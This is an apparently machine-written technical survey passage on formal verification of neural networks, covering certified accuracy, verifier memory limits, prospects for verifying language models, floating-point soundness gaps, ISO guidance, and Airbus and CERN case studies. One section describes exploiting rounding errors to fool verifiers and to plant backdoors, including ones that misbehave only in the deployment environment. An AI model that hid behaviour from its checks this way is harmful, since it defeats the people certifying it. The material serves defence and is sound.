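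Classifiers without certificates exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A developer who wants proofs for changes of up to 2/255 therefore loses more than ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and nearly forty for changes of up to 8/255. TinyImageNet's figures are lower partly because it has 200 classes instead of ten.

Of the two networks for changes of 2/255, the wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also left more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to certify. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 images, after spending about 35 days of computing on them.

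The VGG-16 results don't give a certified accuracy for ImageNet, because the 18 selected properties are not a random sample of images. Randomised smoothing does give one. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify 49% accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% ordinary accuracy, and newer smoothed classifiers may do better. These figures can't be compared directly with the table, because smoothing limits the straight-line distance of the whole change, while the CIFAR-10 proofs limit the change in each pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 1/255 gives a distance of about 1.5, three times the 0.5 radius.

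### The memory limit

The fastest verifiers run on GPUs, so GPU memory limits how large a network they can verify. Bound propagation must store the weights and the coefficients that connect each layer to the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single hidden layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. In 2026 they adapted two techniques used to train large models to split this data across two GPUs.

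Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients. For the network with 262,144 hidden units, it nearly halved peak memory per GPU, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, in deeper networks this version uses interval bounds inside the divided parts, which makes the results much looser.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles the full weights of a layer just before it needs them and deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are identical to those from one GPU. On networks with at least 4,096 units per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

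The saving disappeared in branch and bound, which most hard problems need. There the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each open case. For a digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights over two GPUs raised peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. They tested only two GPUs, so the benefit of using many more is unknown.

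A rough calculation shows how far this is from a large language model. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and reads a 1,000-token prompt, each layer holds about 4.1 million values. A full table of coefficients connecting two such layers would have about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries and take up 67 terabytes, more than a thousand times the memory of the 48-gigabyte GPUs in these experiments. A verifier could compute the table in parts to save memory, but this would not reduce the computation.

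### What has been proved about language models

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved a useful property of a full-size language model's behaviour over a large set of prompts. Existing proofs are narrower. For example, Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers, and Nazeri and colleagues proved lower bounds on harmful responses to a single prompt. Other guarantees are statistical.

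The 2026 competition included a language benchmark, safeNLP, but its networks are small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

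A proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose embedding lies outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof applies only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produces the embeddings.

This difficulty arises because text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. An engineer could list the permitted replacements for each word, but 20 words with five options each already give about 10¹⁴ sentences. It is also unclear which replacements preserve the meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet have adequate mathematical models of tokens and changes in meaning.

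Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. It gives each token a score, converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights, and uses them to average information from the tokens. The conversion, called softmax, is

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The weights always add to 1, but intervals allow both to be 0.88 at once. If both tokens have the value 1, the true average is 1, while the interval bounds run from 0.24 to 1.76. In a real transformer, the values being averaged also depend on the input, so the verifier also has to bound products of uncertain quantities.

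Researchers are actively working on tighter treatments of attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax exactly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) use other methods to make transformer verification more precise.

Long answers add another problem because a language model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so changing one token can alter everything after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a systematic search through a system's possible states, to a bounded version of this problem. PCTL is a logic for statements about probabilities over time, such as "the model reaches a harmful word with probability below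 1%". Bounding the search keeps it manageable, but the result doesn't automatically extend to everything the model could write.

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a specification. Researchers haven't agreed on benchmarks for language, according to the designers of safeNLP, let alone on a formula for "harmful" or "true". Simple properties can be specified, such as that a model never outputs a certain password, but they cover only a small part of what people want from a language model.

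### The case for optimism and the case against

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, constraint solvers and abstract interpretation so far work only on small networks, but progress in scaling suggests that individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become provable.

Optimists can cite ACAS Xu, where queries that once took hours or days now take minutes at most, and VGG-16, a fairly large network. They can also cite Vibecheck, because easier programming lets researchers try more ideas. Developers could choose architectures and training methods that make proofs easier, as certified training already does for image classifiers. A useful property also need not cover all of a model's behaviour.

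Another approach is to replace the transformer with a simpler model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) draws on formal language theory, which studies what different kinds of machine can compute. A weighted automaton reads text one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states and assigns the text a number, such as a probability. This is much easier to analyse than a transformer, but a proof about the automaton applies to the language model only if someone also proves how closely the two agree.

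Sceptics can answer that the successes depend on few inputs or very small changes. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the properties undecided on vision transformers far smaller than any practical language model, even though the largest change was one brightness step. Certified classifiers remain much less accurate than ordinary ones, and splitting the weights over more GPUs doesn't help branch and bound. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case about general properties of existing language models, but the evidence doesn't settle the question for narrow properties of models designed for verification.

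A controlled scaling experiment would help to settle it. Researchers could train a series of transformers with 100,000 to a billion parameters on the same task, then use verifiers to try to prove the same property of each over the same set of inputs. The optimists' forecast would look realistic if the share of proved instances stayed steady while computing time grew roughly in line with the number of parameters, but not if the share collapsed at a few million parameters even with tighter attention bounds. Ladner and colleagues are considering benchmarks that stay the same from year to year, which would show whether the tools are improving or the problems are getting easier.

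For language models, the decisive result would be a proof about an unmodified model that people use. The property could be as simple as never revealing a password, provided the proof covered a set of prompts too large to test one by one, including prompts an attacker might try. A second team should be able to check the proof with a different program.

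## Whether the result holds for the deployed system

A verifier usually treats a neural network as a mathematical function computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network is a program that rounds the result of almost every operation, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the software library. A property that holds for the function can therefore fail for the program. The verifier is a program too, so it also makes rounding errors and may contain bugs.

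### How the order of additions changes an output

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,008, so a verifier could correctly prove that the exact sum is at most 1,009, but a computer that adds the small numbers first would still output 1,010.

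Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The common 64-bit format can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, but only the even ones just above that. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in different orders:

| Order | Computed result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
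| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The verifier computes its bounds with interval arithmetic that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so they always contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the verifier adds the two ones first, its bounds exclude 2⁵³, which is the output of a network that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time. Rounding this way therefore guarantees that a proof holds for the network only if the verifier and the network add in the same order, or if the bounds cover every order.

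In practice the order of addition often differs. One unit of a large network may add thousands of products, and a GPU divides such a sum among many processors. Some libraries also rearrange the arithmetic to save time. The Winograd method, for example, speeds up the layers that process images but causes larger rounding errors.

### Networks that passed verification and then failed

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and ran each with five implementations from PyTorch, a widely used software library. Using 32 images for each classifier gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the running network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled out any such image.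 This happened in 32 of the 64 cases for the Winograd implementation, and in 8 to 18 of the 64 for each of the other four.

These numbers are not failure rates for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. A tiny rounding error was then often enough to change the answer. The largest gap between class scores that their search overcame was 0.00032.

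CROWN's looser linear bounds acted as a safety margin. It proved 29 of the 32 digits robust before the darkening and none afterwards. But when Jia and Rinard designed a network to induce a false proof, CROWN gave one too, and they found counterexamples for all five implementations.

Purpose-built networks can also fail by much more than a tiny margin. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network in which a rounding error hides a whole region of wrong answers. MIPVerify declared all 8,500 variants of it safe with each of three solvers. Most versions disguised to look more like ordinary networks also passed. They then used the method to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input pattern, to a digit classifier, and MIPVerify missed it completely.

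Szász describes backdoors that respond to the computing environment. They detect the number format or the order of additions and make the network misbehave only in the environment where it will be used. A laboratory could test such a network thoroughly on its own computers and never see the fault.

The risk from rounding depends on who supplies the network. If engineers train a network themselves and prove its properties with a comfortable margin, rounding is unlikely to cause a failure. A margin gives little protection against a dishonest supplier, who can choose the weights and may also control how the network runs after certification. Zombori and colleagues point out that a certifier normally examines a network's structure but not details such as the order of additions.

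### Closing the gap between the proof and the program

To allow for rounding error, an engineer might prove robustness for pixel changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because nobody has shown that the rounding error is always smaller than that margin. The network's designer can also make the error as large as they like by rescaling the network's scores.

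Zombori and colleagues stopped their own attack by adding very small random changes to the weights. They expect that other numerical attacks would still work against this defence, so they argue that verifiers should cover the network as computers run it, with floating-point numbers and additions in any order.

There are several ways to approach that goal:

- **Exact fractions.** A verifier can avoid rounding altogether, but exact arithmetic is likely to be very slow on large networks. The result also applies only to a deployed network that computes exactly, and the common software libraries don't offer this.
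- **Outward rounding.** Some bound-propagation verifiers already round every limit in the safe direction. Their proofs hold for particular implementations, so a change to the Winograd method or to a shorter number format can invalidate them. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.
- **Bounds for every order.** Szász announced two verifiers that cover all orders of addition. He reported in February 2026 that they could bound the errors behind these backdoors and that a paper was in preparation.
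- **Restricted numbers.** If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error never exceeds 0.004, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact answer. The proof and the program then agree on all hardware that keeps within this error.

Binarised networks are an extreme case of restricting the numbers a network can use. They avoid the rounding problem but can be very hard to verify for other reasons, as with the traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition.

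Engineers can also verify the final code instead of the network's mathematical description. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues review methods for industrial controllers at the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They note that model checking the code can find bugs introduced when software converts a network between formats. But the network's parameters create an enormous number of possible states, and floating-point operations take a lot of computation to analyse, so in their experience the method doesn't suit large networks.

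### Faults in the verifiers

An ordinary programming mistake in a verifier can also produce a false proof, and the error may go unnoticed if no other tool can solve the same problem.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks that have known counterexamples but are trained so that the usual attacks miss them. The property being checked appears to hold when tested with those attacks, but because a counterexample exists, any verifier that reports a proof is wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in several leading verifiers.

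The 2025 competition included a benchmark made from simple, widely supported layers. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof probably had a bug. The test is useful, but a verifier can pass it by returning "unknown" every time. Passing also gives little evidence about how a verifier handles layers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

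The competition's scoring discourages guesses, but less than the size of the penalty suggests. A correct result scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so claiming an uncertain proof raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 93.75% likely to be right. However, the organisers rarely know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof scores 10 points, just as a true one does.

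Even the validity of a counterexample can depend on rounding. For example, the small network N stays below 0.4 for inputs from 0 to 0.39995, because N(x) = x in that range. If the judges allowed inputs to exceed the range by 0.0001, one tool could prove this property while another submitted 0.40005 as a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of this kind.

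In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and sorted the results:

| Output of the reference program | Points for the counterexample | Effect on tools that claimed a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Penalty of 150 |
| Violates it only if the limits move by up to 0.0001 | 10 | None |
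| Doesn't violate it even then | −150 | None |

The middle row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's, but it also allows a proof and a counterexample for the same property to both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds, and a borderline input could change category on another computer. The rule makes the competition reproducible, but it doesn't show what will happen on a device with different hardware.

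### Checking a proof with a separate program

The most direct protection against a faulty verifier is a certificate, such as those Marabou produces, that a simpler program can check. The checker only has to confirm that the final cases cover all possibilities and that each one leads to a contradiction, so it doesn't need to search.

A checker can do this in exact fractions even if the verifier used rounded numbers, because every floating-point weight is an exact fraction. Suppose the equations for N should combine to give y = 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6, but rounding in the certificate leaves y = 0.5 + 0.001x. Since x lies between −1 and 1, y is at most 0.501, which still contradicts y ≥ 0.6. The checker would reject the certificate if the rounding errors were too large, so the verifier can use fast arithmetic without weakening the final result.

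The overhead depends mainly on the number of final cases. In the ACAS Xu study, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for the first property, which would leave about as many final cases. Each case needs up to 305 multipliers, one for each weighted sum in the network. By a rough calculation, a certificate would contain about 11 million numbers and take up 90 megabytes. Checking it would take around half a billion multiplications, or more if the certificate also had to justify intermediate bounds. This is little work compared with the search, which took nearly three hours per network, although exact fractions are slower than ordinary arithmetic.

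Verifiers that run on GPUs examine many more cases. The slopes and multipliers they use could serve as a certificate, because any permitted values give a valid bound. A checker would only have to repeat the final calculation for each case, not the search for good values. But these values can take a thousand times as much memory as the network's weights, so storing them for every case might be impractical. Certificates can also slow the search, because producing them rules out features such as Marabou's parallel mode.

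A certificate protects against errors in the search. It doesn't establish that the constraints describe the right network, that the specification is right, or that the deployed program rounds the same way.

### What the ISO standards ask for

An assessor has to connect these results to a product that changes over time. The 2023 standard on formal methods and the draft on statistical methods both cover a network's life cycle. In December 2025, the draft was still open for comments and could change before publication.

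| Stage | Formal methods (2023) | Statistical methods (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | – | Specify the expected perturbations, the robustness goals and how to measure them |
| Design and development | Identify the features that the network recognises and check separability | Describe the data, including ranges, noise and missing values, and set thresholds for any new risks |
| Verification and validation | Cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of perturbations | Test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations |
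| Deployment | Consider changed arithmetic and reordered calculations | Check that the changes don't violate the thresholds |
| Operation | Assess robustness on the domain of operation and track changes | Collect representative data regularly and apply the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | – | Repeat the original assessment and document how the network and its domain have changed |
| Retirement | – | Record a final assessment to help with the design of a successor |

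If a network keeps learning in operation, ISO/IEC also require tests on both old and new data, so that better performance on recent inputs doesn't hide worse performance on earlier ones.

The deployment stage matters most for a proof, because engineers often quantise a network before they install it, storing its numbers with fewer bits (for example 8 instead of 32) to save memory and time. Suppose a device stores the biases of N in steps of 0.3. The bias of −0.5 becomes −0.6, and N now outputs 0.6 for every input from 0.6 upwards. The earlier proof that the output always stays below 0.6 no longer applies, even though the test score might hardly change.

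ISO/IEC recommend that developers use statistical methods to assess such a change. They require any such assessment to consider each operation and any reordering, where these apply. If a property was proved for the original network, a statistical check is a weaker substitute for a new proof. Sampling can show that the quantised network usually behaves like the original, but only a new proof covers every input. The new proof should use the quantised weights and account for the device's rounding.

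In operation, the main question is whether the inputs still belong to the domain that the assessment covered. If the specification gives numerical ranges, a short program can check each input and raise an alarm when, for example, an aircraft exceeds the speeds that the proof covers. Proofs of local robustness are harder to monitor because almost no new photograph lies inside the small box around a test image, so monitoring has to rely mostly on the regular tests on new data.

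### Aviation guidance and a case from Airbus

Aviation authorities have considered formal methods for several years. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) cites a concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The concept paper was EASA's first usable guidance on machine learning and covered Level 1 applications, which assist people. EASA lists local stability among the properties to assess when verifying a trained model, and aviation guidance recommends formal methods as one way to show compliance.

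In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report that applies formal methods to a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) connects this work with ARP6983, the aerospace industry's recommended practice for developing machine learning. The guidance was still in development in 2024, so applicants will need the current editions.

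Airbus wanted to replace slow simulations of the stress on aircraft parts. Maintenance schedules are often based on the worst case and on the assumption that all aircraft in a fleet have similar flight histories. If engineers could calculate the stress on each aircraft from its own flights, they could replace parts only when necessary. Ducoffe and colleagues tested networks that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads. Each network has about 77,000 parameters, with two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each.

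The local stability requirement applied at 1,000 test points. When each load changed by up to 5% of its own value, a predicted stress with a magnitude above 10, in normalised units, was allowed to change by at most 5%, and a smaller one by at most 1.

Airbus had checked stability by sampling possible changes at random, which was slow and covered only some of them. Ducoffe and colleagues ran three methods in sequence. They first used an attack to search for a violation at each point, trying to push each of the 81 outputs both too high and too low. Where the attack found no violation, they used CROWN to try to prove stability. They then used a mixed-integer solver on the points that CROWN could not prove stable. The table gives results for a network after 2 passes through the training data and another after 500.

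| Method | Decided, 2 passes | Seconds | Decided, 500 passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 unstable | 10.7 | 448 unstable | 11.5 |
| CROWN | 554 stable | 2.0 | 529 stable | 1.9 |
| Mixed-integer solver | 4 stable | 3.9 | 23 stable | 307 |
| All three in sequence | 1,000 | 16.6 | 1,000 | 320 |
| Mixed-integer solver alone | 1,000 | 267 | 1,000 | 1,091 |

The sequence was 16 times as fast as the solver alone on one network and about 3 times as fast on the other. Both early steps saved time on the network after 500 passes, where the process took 580 seconds without CROWN and 827 without the attack. In the full sequence, the solver still took 96% of the total time to decide the last 23 points, an average of 13 seconds each.

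The attack found every unstable point, so the formal methods added no counterexamples. They did prove that the other points were stable, which no attack could have done. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may be necessary once the networks become more stable.

About 45% of the points failed, and longer training didn't help. Some failures may come from the property rather than the network. Suppose one load adds 100 to a stress and another subtracts 60, so the stress is 40. If the first effect grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 57 = 48, a change of 20%. A perfectly accurate network would therefore violate the rule wherever large loads partly cancel. The allowed change also drops abruptly at the threshold, from 1 for a stress of 10 to about 0.5 for a stress of 10.1. Most counterexamples occurred above 10, and Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating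 looser limits.

Later work at Airbus tried to train the networks to be more stable. Ducoffe reports that certified training of separate networks for five problematic outputs reduced the success rate of attacks by 5% to 10% compared with earlier models.

The tested networks were research prototypes, and the results don't carry over to the versions that Airbus will eventually use. But the whole check took between 17 seconds and about 5 minutes on a desktop-class processor, so engineers could repeat it after every round of training or quantisation. Results for points that only the mixed-integer solver decided should be treated with the most caution, because that solver uses floating-point arithmetic, as MIPVerify does. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment covers only 1,000 points and their surroundings, not the full range of loads.

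### Controllers whose outputs affect their next inputs

A controller's decisions affect what it will measure next, unlike the stress predictor, which doesn't influence the loads on the aircraft. A proof about a single decision by a controller may therefore not establish that the whole system is safe.

Researchers at CERN verified properties of a neural network that controls a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. One property that Fink and colleagues describe is whether the controller can ever choose a fan speed in a given range. The verifier tries to prove that it never does. A counterexample is a good result here, because it is an input that makes the fan run at the desired speed.

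This property concerns one decision at a time, but a requirement that the temperature never exceed 60 °C concerns a sequence of decisions, and checking it needs a model of how the tower responds to the fans. One method computes all the temperatures the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Any overestimate of the temperature range grows from step to step, and the result usually covers only a limited number of steps.

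Another method is to find a rule that holds from each step to the next. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever the temperature is at most 60 °C, it will also be at most 60 °C one step later. If the system starts within that limit, it then stays within it forever. In practice the rule usually has to include other quantities, such as how fast the temperature is rising. Fink and colleagues say that finding valid rules for large networks remains difficult. The proof also depends on the model of the tower, so it may not hold if a worn fan moves less air than the model assumes.

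Even a successful proof may not be enough for approval. Fink and colleagues write that the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. They therefore have to rely on newer standards for guidance, including the ISO/IEC series on robustness and a standard for road vehicles. These recommend that a safety engineer first states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a specialist translates those limits into a form that a verifier accepts. The three often use different terms for the same thing, so they may need several attempts before the verifier proves the property the safety engineer meant.
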